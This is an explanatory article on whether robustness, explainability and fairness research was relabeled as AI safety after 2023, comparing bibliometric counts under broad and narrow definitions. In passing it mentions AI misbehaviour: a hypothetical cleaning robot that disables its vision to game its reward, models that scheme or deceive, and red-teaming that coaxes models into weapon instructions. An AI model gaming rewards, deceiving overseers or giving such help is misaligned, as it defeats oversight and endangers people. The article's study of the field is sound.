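# Relabeling of machine learning work as AI safety since 2023, and how to count the real growth

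## What does "AI safety" mean, and what would count as relabeling?

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. People work on it at universities, companies that build AI models, government institutes and nonprofits. They study problems ranging from errors and bias in software already in use to the possibility that humans lose control of a future system.

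Research described as AI safety has grown steeply since 2023. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) applied a fairly strict definition and still found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Looser definitions include far more papers, which makes it hard to tell how much of the work is new. Well before 2023, researchers studied how models fail on strange inputs, how to explain a model's decisions, whether algorithms discriminate, how to filter abusive text and how well models do on tests, though many did so under other names. Relabeling means presenting the same kind of work as "safety" without changing the work itself. It is a hypothesis that may be true of some fields and not others. Testing it requires a fixed definition of "AI safety" and a way to distinguish relabeling from other causes of measured growth.

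### The broad sense and the narrow sense

In the broad sense, AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, including bias, errors and offensive output. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a philosophical paper, defends almost exactly this definition. In the narrow sense, more clearly called "catastrophic-risk work", AI safety is research that aims to prevent mass harm from AI, such as humans losing control of a system, or a system helping someone with weapons or a large cyberattack.

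Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many people who would endorse the broad definition if asked apply something closer to the narrow one. They draw on a philosophical distinction between the manifest concept, which people think they are using, and the operative concept, which determines how they classify cases in practice. For example, a researcher may define AI safety on a questionnaire as preventing harm from AI, then leave every paper on algorithmic bias off an AI safety reading list. Whichever definition is better, a count based on asking researchers whether they work on safety will mix the two.

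Two tests that Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention together show the difference between the two senses. One checks whether a language model will give instructions for synthesizing dangerous chemical compounds, which is AI safety in both senses if the compounds could kill large numbers of people. The other checks whether the model will produce hate speech, which is AI safety only in the broad sense. Both tests can use the same method. Someone writes prompts, collects the answers and works out what share of them are unacceptable. The tests then differ only in the harm they check for, so nobody can identify catastrophic-risk work by its method alone.

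Definitions in use often fall between the narrow and broad senses. Silva's safety class covers research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This wording resembles the narrow sense, but 37% of the papers in the class name no harm in their abstracts. A paper on the inner workings of a language model, for example, can qualify without mentioning catastrophe.

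Both definitions also depend on what research aims at, and a stated aim is easy to change. Taken strictly, the broad definition excludes a 2018 robustness experiment that a researcher did out of curiosity but includes an exact repeat whose author opens with a paragraph about accidents. Silva ran into a practical version of this problem. One language model scored how central safety or ethics was to each candidate paper, based on its title and abstract, and a second model did the same for a sample. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. On whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all, kappa was 0.89. Part of the gap is statistical, because two models that pass most papers will often agree by chance, and a measure less sensitive to this gives 0.79 for centrality. Still, aims seem harder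 to judge from an abstract than subject matter. A test for relabeling therefore has to look at methods and at the harm that researchers actually measure.

### From superintelligence to machine learning

The word "safety" came to AI largely from people who worried about machines far more capable than any that existed. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the worry to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a clever enough machine could raise its own intelligence, use the gain to find further improvements, and soon far surpass people. Their organization, the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), set out to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an "intelligence explosion". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky asked whether a mind at or beyond the human level would be benevolent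 or hostile, and described the architecture a benevolent one would need.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) called the ethical issues of superintelligence "quite distinct" from those of existing automation and information systems. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy proposed a new science aimed at building intelligent systems that could prove their own safety even while improving themselves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, however, covered both near-future issues and AI more intelligent than humans in a single chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Even so, research on the mistakes of an ordinary image classifier did not obviously count as AI safety.

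*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated AI safety as the problem of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that emerges from the poor design of real AI systems. The authors were machine learning researchers at Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, and they thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence were unnecessary and likely to make the discussion speculative. They illustrated five research problems with an imagined office-cleaning robot. The first is negative side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because that route is quicker. The second is reward hacking, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. The third is scalable oversight, because the owners can't check every item the robot throws away and it has to behave well on rare feedback. The fourth is safe exploration, since the robot might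 try a wet mop on an electrical outlet while learning. The fifth is robustness to distributional shift, since habits that work in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor.

The agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" fits neither the narrow nor the broad sense of the term. It includes harms that nobody would call catastrophic, such as a broken vase, and it lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy separately, as related problems that sometimes overlap with accidents. The paper also acknowledges that some of its material is older, and it reviews at length the sizable existing literature on distributional shift and safe exploration. Machine learning researchers were therefore gathering older work under the heading of safety by 2016 at the latest.

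*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the 2016 paper, divided the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring (detecting malicious use and unexpected behavior), alignment (building models that represent and safely pursue human values) and systemic safety (using machine learning against wider threats such as cyberattacks). The 2016 paper had listed attacks on machine learning systems as a related problem, under security. The 2021 paper included them in safety, as one of the two parts of robustness. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the 2021 agenda as broader, and points to monitoring and systemic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues supported research on privacy, fairness and ethics but left it outside their scope. A robustness researcher who put "safety" in a title in 2022 could therefore cite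 this agenda, while a fairness researcher would have needed a different source.

### A broad count from 2020

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) uses bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, to measure the field, concentrating on work from 1985 to 2019. It divides AI safety into technical, ethics and policy branches. Within the technical branch, it places fairness and value alignment under specifying a system's purpose, adversarial robustness under robustness, and explainability, interpretability and privacy under "assurance", which covers monitoring and understanding a system in operation.

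The search covered Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, with queries adjusted until about nine in ten sampled results fitted the topic. Research activity rose significantly from 2015, and interpretability and explainable AI together contributed more to the growth than any other subfield.

In an appendix, Juric and colleagues printed the queries that determined which papers they included. The query for adversarial robustness was the phrase "adversarial examples". For explainability, a paper needed the word "explainable" together with "machine learning" or a term for AI. Neither query required the word "safety", which had its own query. Common techniques among the results include decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, and the journal with the most technical articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. This literature has little to do with superintelligence,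 which someone in 2019 might have thought was the main concern of AI safety.

The study shows that "AI safety" was already used broadly in 2020. Juric and colleagues applied the term themselves, so the study does not show that the researchers whose papers they covered used it. They also acknowledge that they did not read every paper.

Other observers kept the narrower usage. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes three separate fields: AI safety, fair machine learning, and work on robots and control systems that interact with people. According to the paper, AI safety centered on fear of extinction, while fair machine learning centered on fear of inequality. AI safety did not yet have its own conference, only workshops and panels at larger meetings. Anyone who claims that explainability "became" safety in 2023 therefore has to specify whose definition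 of safety they are using.

### Five fields before 2023

Robustness researchers wanted models to keep working under unusual or hostile inputs. Some studied distributional shift, where a model receives data unlike its training data. They commonly assumed that the mix of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, p(y|x), stays fixed. Amodei and colleagues objected that nobody can test this assumption, so a model can fail silently. Others studied attacks, and by 2021, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, most of that research dealt with one formal problem: given a model f and an input x with correct label y, find a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y while the size of the change, ‖δ‖ₚ, stays below a small bound ε. They thought the field relied too heavily on this simplification. Malware, for example, has to get past the detector but need not resemble any particular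 harmless program.

Explainability researchers tried to show why a model had reached a given decision. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the older methods as fairly coarse, such as a picture showing which parts of an input most affected the output. They contrast these with mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain more fully how the computation inside a model causes its output. Explainability researchers had not agreed on what counted as an explanation. Juric and colleagues report that some papers accepted a decision tree, a set of rules or an image as a good explanation, mostly on intuition, and that few researchers had tested whether people understood the results.

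Fairness researchers worked on algorithms that treat people unequally. Andrus and colleagues trace the concern to the data-mining community of the mid-2000s and credit a ProPublica investigation of racial inequality in pretrial detention software with speeding it up. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency grew into a conference, now called FAccT. Much of the technical work involved defining a fairness criterion and enforcing it by altering the training data, the training process or the model's outputs. Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, while group fairness requires that acceptance or error rates match across groups. Researchers knew that no algorithm can satisfy certain combinations of these criteria.

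Content moderation researchers built classifiers that flag hateful or toxic text, and methods that keep language models from producing it. There is less evidence of how they described themselves than there is for the other fields. Silva cites papers from 2020 to 2022 that found toxicity and hate-speech classifiers harmed racialized users, especially speakers of African American English, and that presented the finding as ethics. Yet Silva also counts those classifiers among "safety's own interventions". The safety label can therefore be applied retroactively to work whose critics did not use it.

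Researchers tested capabilities by comparing models on benchmarks, standard sets of problems that anyone could run on any model. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe the general aim of capability testing as estimating a system's performance ceiling. The idea that such tests might uncover danger already existed, since Hendrycks and colleagues counted scanning models for capabilities as part of monitoring. But Juric and colleagues had no query for capability testing, even though their categories were broad. The works that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite for dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, date from 2023 and 2024.

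### Four sources of apparent growth

Relabeling can make a chart show many more safety researchers in 2025 than in 2020 when the same authors are using the same methods under new titles. To detect it, one can compare the models, data and measures of success in papers the same researchers published before and after 2023. If only the title, abstract and introduction differ, then on almost any reading the work was relabeled. The new label may still be accurate, since someone who studied robustness in 2019 to prevent car crashes was already doing AI safety in the broad sense. Safetywashing, by contrast, means presenting general capability gains or token efforts as progress on safety.

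Switching means that researchers from another field change the problem they work on. The evidence for it is that the same authors publish on new problems. Their methods may well carry over, so switching is easy to confuse with relabeling. Threat models help to separate the two. A threat model, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, spells out an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. If the attacker in a researcher's old papers wanted a model to misclassify an input and the attacker in the new ones wants a model's help making a weapon, the researcher has switched, even if half the code is the same.

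Entry means that people new to research, or newly hired, start out in safety. New authors in a dataset are a sign of entry, but some may be experienced researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gathered 6,442 safety and ethics papers by 20,690 authors from twelve conferences. Only 4,564 of those authors, about 22%, wrote two or more of the papers. The collection has one paper by each of the others, which is not enough to show whether their work changed. It also excludes work outside safety and ethics, so a researcher with ten years of work on image recognition looks the same as a first-year student. Telling entry from switching requires each author's full publication record, plus hiring data for company staff who do not publish.

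Wider counting is apparent growth that comes from including more kinds of work in the count, even if researchers change nothing. The evidence is a changed inclusion rule, which readers can find in the methods section if the counter published it. Silva compared her classification with Roytburg and Miller's, which covers overlapping conferences. The two agreed closely on ethics, but Roytburg and Miller's safety class was wider because it includes robustness and explainability, which Silva puts in a separate class. Comparing a strict count for 2020 with a broad one for 2025 would add the difference between the rules to the field's apparent growth. The field might even appear to shrink if the broad count by Juric and colleagues were compared with a strict recent one. Readers can check for this by applying both rules to the same year's papers.

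A label-based count includes self-described safety work and anything that matches safety keywords, so it lumps these sources together. Roytburg and Miller's procedure shows how wording can matter even when a language model screens the papers. They scored each paper by the share of its keyword matches that came from a safety list rather than an ethics list, so adding one listed safety term to a fairness paper's abstract moves it from "pure ethics" to "mixed". A content-based count applies one fixed definition to what each paper or team does. It should filter out relabeling and wider counting, to the extent that the person or model sorting the work can judge its content correctly.

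### An invented laboratory

In 2021, all ten people in a hypothetical laboratory study image classifiers. Eight look for tiny pixel changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes, and two work out which pixels drove a given decision. The introductions to their papers mention cars that misread stop signs and doctors who need to check a diagnosis, but none of the titles contain the word "safety".

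By 2024 the laboratory works on language models. Three of the original eight have relabeled their work. They still measure how far accuracy falls under small hostile changes, now to the characters of a question, but they call this the safety of language models. Three others have switched, and use similar search techniques to find out whether an altered prompt can get a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. The last two have left for a carmaker, and two doctoral students have joined the three who switched, which counts as entry. The six who stayed and the two students all now put "safety" in their titles. The two explainability researchers work out which words drove an answer and still title their papers "explaining", but the compiler of an annual list of safety researchers has decided to include explainability, which is wider counting.

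| Counting rule | Safety researchers in 2021 | Safety researchers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles that contain "safety" | 0 | 8 |
| The compiler's list, which gains explainability in between | 0 | 10 |
| Fixed broad definition | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed narrow definition | 0 | 5 |

Under the fixed broad definition there is no growth, because the 2021 work already aimed to prevent harm. Under the fixed narrow definition the growth is five people, the three who switched and the two students. The broad row therefore misses a real change in what half the laboratory does, and the first two rows overstate it.

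The three relabelers differ from their colleagues on the weapons project in that they count a wrong answer as a successful attack, while their colleagues count a usable instruction for a weapon. The relabelers arguably did change their methods somewhat, since altering a character in a sentence is a different computation from nudging a pixel, and language models fail in ways that image classifiers do not. In real cases, "the same methods" will be a matter of degree.

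## How much has published safety research grown under a broad and a narrow definition?

Under Silva's narrow definition, the number of safety papers at ten leading AI conferences grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025. Analysts who use broad definitions count many more safety papers and usually find slower growth, in one case only 66% over five years. Both results can be correct, and comparing them gives a first idea of how much of the growth relabeling could explain.

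### A narrow count of 69,290 papers

Silva collected the titles and abstracts of main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 at four machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three natural language processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three conferences on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). About three quarters of the 69,290 papers come from the machine learning conferences and 2.5% from the ethics and society conferences. She left out workshops, journals, preprints and some conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

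Each paper went into one of four classes according to its main focus. "Ethics" covers harms to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. "Safety", the fairly narrow class described earlier, covers aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. "Reliability" covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for models that do one narrow task or are already in use. Everything else is general machine learning. The reliability class matters most for relabeling. A paper on how small pixel changes fool an image classifier belongs there whether it appeared in 2020 or 2025, even if its title contains the word "safety".

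Borderline papers needed extra rules. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even when the researchers study tiny models built for the purpose. Papers on social bias in language models count as ethics unless they treat bias mainly as a problem of making advanced models safe. Work on adversarial inputs counts as reliability for narrow vision models and as safety for large language models or agents built on them.

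Silva used language models to sort the papers because keyword searches can't separate the senses of a word like "alignment", which can also mean lining up two images. A cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek screened all 69,290 abstracts, with instructions to choose ethics or safety in unclear cases. This produced 3,172 candidate safety papers. A newer version of the model then used a much longer prompt to score whether safety was a side note, one of two equal goals or the primary goal of each candidate. Silva dropped the papers where safety was a side note and kept 2,182.

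| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

(The figure for 2021 and 2022 is what remains of the total of 2,182 after subtracting the other years.)

Part of the 38-fold increase comes from the growth of the conferences, which accepted 2.9 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Safety's share of those papers grew 13-fold, and 13 times 2.9 gives 38. There were as many safety papers in 2023 as in the three previous years combined, and about 90% of the increase since 2020 came after 2023. Ethics papers, meanwhile, rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

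*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026 and shows a similar pattern. The number of safety papers grew more than a hundredfold and their share more than 25-fold, with the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024. These multiples are larger than Silva's mostly, it seems, because the period starts a year earlier, when there were almost no safety papers, and ends a year later. The agreement on timing is more informative than the multiples, although the two analyses cover many of the same papers.

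### How much weight the 38-fold figure can bear

The 2020 count is so small that a few classification errors would change the growth multiple substantially. If Silva's models had missed ten safety papers that year, the true growth would be 29-fold, and if they had wrongly included ten, it would be 53-fold. Ten errors in the 2025 count would barely change the multiple.

Silva checked the sorting by having Gemma, an open model from Google, repeat both stages on samples. For the four-way sorting, she drew 100 papers from each class. When the results were weighted to reflect the whole collection, the two models chose the same class for 95% of papers, with a kappa of 0.85. Agreement was weaker on the later judgment of how central safety is to a paper, with a kappa of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). The sample for that stage included every paper about race, because race was the study's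 main subject, and only 100 other papers from the safety class.

One author then read the abstracts that the two models classified differently. On whether safety or ethics was central, the author agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases. This is some reassurance, though the author had also helped to define the categories. In the screening stage, the author agreed with the study's model in only 12 of 30 cases. In the other 18, the model had kept papers that the author would have dropped, such as work on bias in the statistical sense. The later stage removes many such papers. Nobody checked the cases where both models agreed, so any errors they share would remain in the count.

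The judgment about aims greatly affects the growth rate. Silva reports that the share of confirmed papers was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the share of candidates in every year, and concludes that the generous screening did not create the trend. This is right about the rise in percentage points, which is close to six either way, but not about the multiple. If the gap was 1.5 points in both 2020 and 2025, candidates rose from about 2% of accepted papers to about 8%, a fourfold increase in share, compared with a 13-fold increase for confirmed papers.

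The same arithmetic implies that safety was a central aim of about a quarter of the candidates in 2020 and about four fifths in 2025. Silva takes the change to mean that safety research became more committed as it grew. It could also mean that researchers learned to put safety at the front of the abstract. Relabeling would produce the same pattern when a model sorts papers by title and abstract alone, and it would have the most effect on the most subjective step in the procedure. Silva plans to sort a sample again from full texts, which could help settle the question.

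The rule about hostile inputs also lets some relabeled work into the count. The three relabelers in the invented laboratory kept the same measure of success but moved from images to language models, so Silva's rules classify their old papers as reliability and their new ones as safety. The written definition stays the same every year, but the field's general move to language models shifts some work from reliability to safety. Silva's count therefore excludes the simplest kind of relabeling, in which a researcher publishes another image-classifier paper under a new title, but it is weaker against changes of wording or target.

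### Broader definitions

Roytburg and Miller started from a larger pool of 102,329 papers, including workshop papers published in the proceedings and papers from Findings, a secondary publication route at the language conferences. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety phrases or 102 ethics phrases. The safety phrases range from "self-replication" and "shutdown problem" to "distributional shift", "explainability", "testing" and "validation".

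Roytburg and Miller tested the safety phrases on 225 papers they had labeled by hand. The phrases picked up 91% of the safety papers, which is probably an overestimate because the example safety papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the phrases. The phrases also had a false-positive rate of 41%, so Roytburg and Miller added a second filter, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They told it that AI safety concerns making advanced systems "robust, reliable, and behave as intended", and named robustness and interpretability as topics to include. Two people checked a sample of 120 decisions and agreed closely with each other (kappa of 0.925) and almost as closely with the model.

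After both filters, 6,442 papers remained. Roytburg and Miller's yearly totals combine safety with ethics: 510 in 2020, 667 in 2021, 938 in 2022, 1,181 in 2023, 1,871 in 2024 and 1,275 in 2025. The 2025 total is lower because the databases they used did not yet include that year's NeurIPS and ICML proceedings. The combined total grew 3.7-fold from 2020 to 2024. Silva found 17-fold growth in safety over the same four years, but the definition of safety does not explain the whole difference, because ethics papers make up about half of Roytburg and Miller's broader collection and grew more slowly in Silva's data.

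Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) use a still broader definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They count research that identifies or reduces harm, or makes models safer or more reliable, at any point from training to everyday use. Their eight categories include bias, privacy, policy, interpretability and general testing of what models can do. Their alignment category includes making a system "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions better can qualify.

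Strauss and colleagues first kept papers that matched single words as common as "control", "risk" and "evaluation", which removed only about half of them, and then used an OpenAI model to remove about two thirds of the rest. This left 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439 on generative AI, or 12.5%. Silva's safety papers are 3.1% of her collection over a similar period. The difference comes partly from the definition and partly from the selection, since Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI research from five companies and six American universities. How much each contributes can't be determined from the two percentages.

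The broadest definition comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research, and that output grew by 312%, or about fourfold. It warns that the definition leaves room for interpretation and that ETO's model produces some false positives. The topics in an earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, include data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and the detection of unusual inputs, which suggests that ETO counts much of the older literature.

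ETO's growth rates also vary widely by country. In ETO's Research Almanac, the number of English-language safety articles with at least one American author grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 365% for China. American growth was lower even though many of the companies and institutes behind the recent attention to catastrophic risk are American. This is probably because the United States already had a large literature on robustness, fairness and explanation in 2019, so a surge in newer topics added proportionally little.

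### The same papers under two definitions

A difference between the totals of two collections could have too many explanations, so Silva matched individual papers by title. Roytburg and Miller's collection has 5,446 papers from conferences that she also covered, and she found 4,317 of them in her own data. Roytburg and Miller had classified 1,882 of the matched papers as safety. Silva's screening sorted those 1,882 as follows (paper counts are calculated from her percentages).

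| Silva's class for the 1,882 papers | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | about 514 | 27.3% |
| Reliability | about 583 | 31.0% |
| General machine learning | about 604 | 32.1% |
| Ethics | about 181 | 9.6% |

About one in four papers that count as safety under the broad definition also count as safety under the narrow one. This overstates the overlap, because Silva compared Roytburg and Miller's classes with her initial screening, not with the confirmed papers. If confirmation removed the usual three in ten papers, the overlap would be closer to one in five. The ethics classes agree far better, at 81.1%. Silva's scheme puts most explainability papers outside both safety and ethics.

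The real conflict between the definitions is over the reliability papers, because only Roytburg and Miller follow the agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues in counting robustness as safety. Neither side is mistaken. As Silva suggests, a reader who thinks safety includes preventing ordinary failures should add these papers back in.

The third in general machine learning is harder to count as safety under any definition. According to Silva, these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. Her example is conservative reinforcement learning, where researchers train a system to be cautious about actions that its data barely cover, often just to make it perform better. So some of the broad count probably consists of papers that only share vocabulary with safety research, even though a language model reviewed the keyword matches. Silva's own model may also have misclassified some real safety papers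 as general machine learning, and nobody has reported a human check of the matched papers that would show how many.

Most of the safety papers in Silva's narrow count are missing from Roytburg and Miller's broader collection. Her screening found 3,172 safety papers, but her percentages imply that only about 680 of them matched papers in the collection. Some are missing because the collection lacks NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2025. The search phrases probably account for many more, since the safety list includes "jailbreaking" and "AI alignment research" but not the plain word "alignment". Although Roytburg and Miller's definition is broader, their search is narrower in some areas, so subtracting one study's total from the other's would not show how much older work the broad definition adds.

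### How a broad definition raises the level and can lower the growth rate

Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers also published 500 papers a year on robustness and similar older topics, in addition to Silva's narrow safety papers, and that a broad definition includes them in every year. Adding them raises the 2020 count from 34 to 534 and the 2025 count from 1,282 to 1,782, which reduces growth from 38-fold to 3.3-fold. The field gains 1,248 papers under either definition, but the starting point is much larger under the broad one.

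More generally, let n₀ and n₁ be the narrow counts in the first and last years, and b₀ and b₁ the counts of older work. The growth factor under the broad definition is

(n₁ + b₁) / (n₀ + b₀) = w × (n₁ / n₀) + (1 − w) × (b₁ / b₀), where w = n₀ / (n₀ + b₀).

The broad growth rate is an average of how fast each part grew, weighted by its size at the start. In the example, the narrow papers make up 6.4% of the total in 2020, so their 38-fold growth gets much less weight than the flat older work. The broad rate is lower than the narrow rate whenever the older work grew more slowly than the narrow papers, and higher if it grew faster. Conferences expanded, so assuming that the older work stayed at 500 papers a year is probably too pessimistic. If it had grown 2.9-fold along with the conferences, the total would have risen from 534 to 2,733, or 5.1-fold.

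Relabeling affects the count when the counting rule follows what researchers call their work. Suppose that in 2020 none of the researchers who wrote the 500 older papers called them safety, and that by 2025 all of them did, without changing the research. A count based on the label would then rise from 34 to 1,782.

| Counting rule | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva's narrow count (real) | 34 | 1,282 | 38-fold |
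| Narrow count plus 500 older papers every year (invented) | 534 | 1,782 | 3.3-fold |
| Narrow count plus older papers that grow with the conferences (invented) | 534 | 2,733 | 5.1-fold |
| Narrow count plus the 500 older papers once their authors call them safety (invented) | 34 | 1,782 | 52-fold |

The second and last rows describe the same research, but the last row counts 500 papers as new safety work when only their description is new. Relabeling inflates measured growth only if the count depends on how papers are labeled. Two people who each apply a fixed definition can still disagree about whether the field grew threefold or 38-fold, but that disagreement comes from their definitions rather than from relabeling.

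Slow growth in a broad count is therefore no evidence against a real surge in narrower work. The 38-fold growth Silva reports also doesn't show that research on preventing harm from AI has grown nearly that fast overall, because much of that research was already under way in 2020 and she counts it outside her safety class. Silva says she will release her labels when the paper is accepted. Anyone could then add the reliability class to the safety class for each year and replace the invented 500 with real numbers.

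### Three tiers within the narrow count

Silva's narrow class is still broader than catastrophic-risk work. Her model assigned each of the 2,182 papers a primary subfield. The largest are interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398), which together make up 72% of the total. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, and alignment training means training a model to behave as people intend. The table below groups the subfields into three tiers, each inside the one above it.

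| Tier | What it includes | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safety papers | Every subfield in Silva's safety class | 2,182 | 100% |
| Work aimed at the problems of advanced AI | Scalable oversight (113), agent foundations (37), monitoring (18) and model organisms (3), plus the 28 papers in the next row | 199 | 9.1% |
| Work most directly about catastrophe | Scheming and deception (14), dangerous-capability evaluation (11), control (2) and biorisk (1) | 28 | 1.3% |

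Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't fully check. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical theory about how an ideal agent would reason and choose. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it. Scheming means that a model secretly pursues its own aims. Control means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to get around its safeguards.

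The boundary of the middle tier is debatable. Some scalable oversight research mainly helps companies train better chatbots, which is a reason to leave it out. Much interpretability research comes from people who want to detect deception in future systems, which is a reason to include some of it. Including all 761 interpretability papers would make the middle tier nearly five times as large. In Silva's check, the two models chose the same group of subfields for 85% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.83. However, that check measured agreement on groups, while the tiers depend on individual subfields, some of which have only one to three papers.

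The 28 papers whose primary subfield is named for a catastrophic risk are a minimum count of the research that bears on catastrophe, because each paper has only one primary subfield. A study that tries to trick a model into explaining how to make a biological weapon may well count as red-teaming, and some papers on training models to refuse such requests would count as alignment training or safeguards. Silva therefore goes too far in describing catastrophic risk as almost absent from peer-reviewed safety research on the basis of the 28 papers.

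The choice of venues lowers the number further. Silva excluded workshops and datasets-and-benchmarks tracks, and a researcher might send a test of dangerous capabilities to one of those tracks. One of the best-known studies of this kind, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, is in Silva's reference list as a preprint. Companies also publish test results in the documents that accompany new models, and researchers who work on control and scheming often post their results on web forums first. Strauss and colleagues drew most of their papers from OpenAlex, a large database that contained nothing by Anthropic, one of the companies that publish most on safety, so they had to collect its research from its website. Nobody has applied Silva's categories to all this material, so it is unknown how much the count misses. Head counts of researchers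 avoid part of the problem because they can include people who never submit to conferences.

The subfield table combines all six years, so it can't be used to calculate growth rates for the tiers. Silva does give yearly shares for some larger groups, from which paper counts can be estimated. Agent foundations had about six papers in 2020 (17.6% of 34 safety papers) and about eight in 2025 (0.6% of 1,282), so the amount of published theory barely changed, although Silva writes that it "almost disappeared". Interpretability and monitoring together grew from about 19 papers to about 417, and work on attacking, testing, training or constraining models grew from about six to about 770. The shares can't be used to trace the middle tier, because its subfields are spread across four groups and the five that belong with tests and threats have fewer than 15 papers each. The 2020 shares are also sensitive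 to small changes, since one paper more or less among 34 changes a group's share by about three percentage points.

The pooled table sets an upper limit on the middle tier's share of the growth. The narrow count rose by 1,248 papers between 2020 and 2025. Even if all 199 middle-tier papers had appeared in 2025, they would account for at most 16% of the increase, and the 28 most directly about catastrophe for about 2%. At least 84% of the measured growth therefore came from other subfields, mainly interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training. Interpretability and red-teaming have obvious predecessors in the older research on explanation and robustness.

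## Did robustness and explainability research become safety research?

The evidence is mixed on whether much of Silva's narrow count is relabeled work by researchers who once attacked image classifiers or explained models' decisions. Researchers who attack models kept many of their habits, but they often study a different harm now and judge success by a different test. Most of the older explainability work falls outside the narrow count.

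### Attacks on machine learning before chatbots

People were attacking machine learning systems long before chatbots. Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the subject, dates the earliest work to 2004–2006 and his own group's attack on training data to 2012. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, a 2013 paper, led to thousands more papers by showing that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel images with high confidence. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who co-wrote the 2021 agenda of Hendrycks and colleagues, gives a well-known example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A model classified a picture as a tabby cat with 88% confidence, then as guacamole with 99% confidence after an almost invisible change.

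These researchers often called their subject security. Carlini introduced himself to an audience of alignment researchers as "a computer security person". According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), safety work traditionally aims to stop a system from harming the world around it, often by accident, while security work aims to protect the system from people who want to exploit it. Funders also separated the two. The US National Science Foundation's program on safe learning systems excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, while the defense research agency DARPA funded such research through a separate program.

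Robustness and safety research overlapped in work on chatbots. Developers trained language models to refuse harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues credit this training with reducing accidental harm. Security researchers then showed that hostile users could easily get around it. Robustness researchers therefore didn't have to relabel their work for it to count as safety research, because the defenses they were breaking were now safety measures.

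### What carried over

Robustness researchers kept their methods when they moved into safety. They still begin with a threat model, report an attack success rate (the share of attempts that get the attacker the intended result), and use adversarial training, which means attacking a model during training and teaching it to handle the attacks. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) applied this method to language six months before the release of ChatGPT. Human testers searched for the attacks and found it harder to come up with new ones after the first round of training. The paper describes a large and growing literature on attacks against language models, so this part of the move began before the surge in safety papers.

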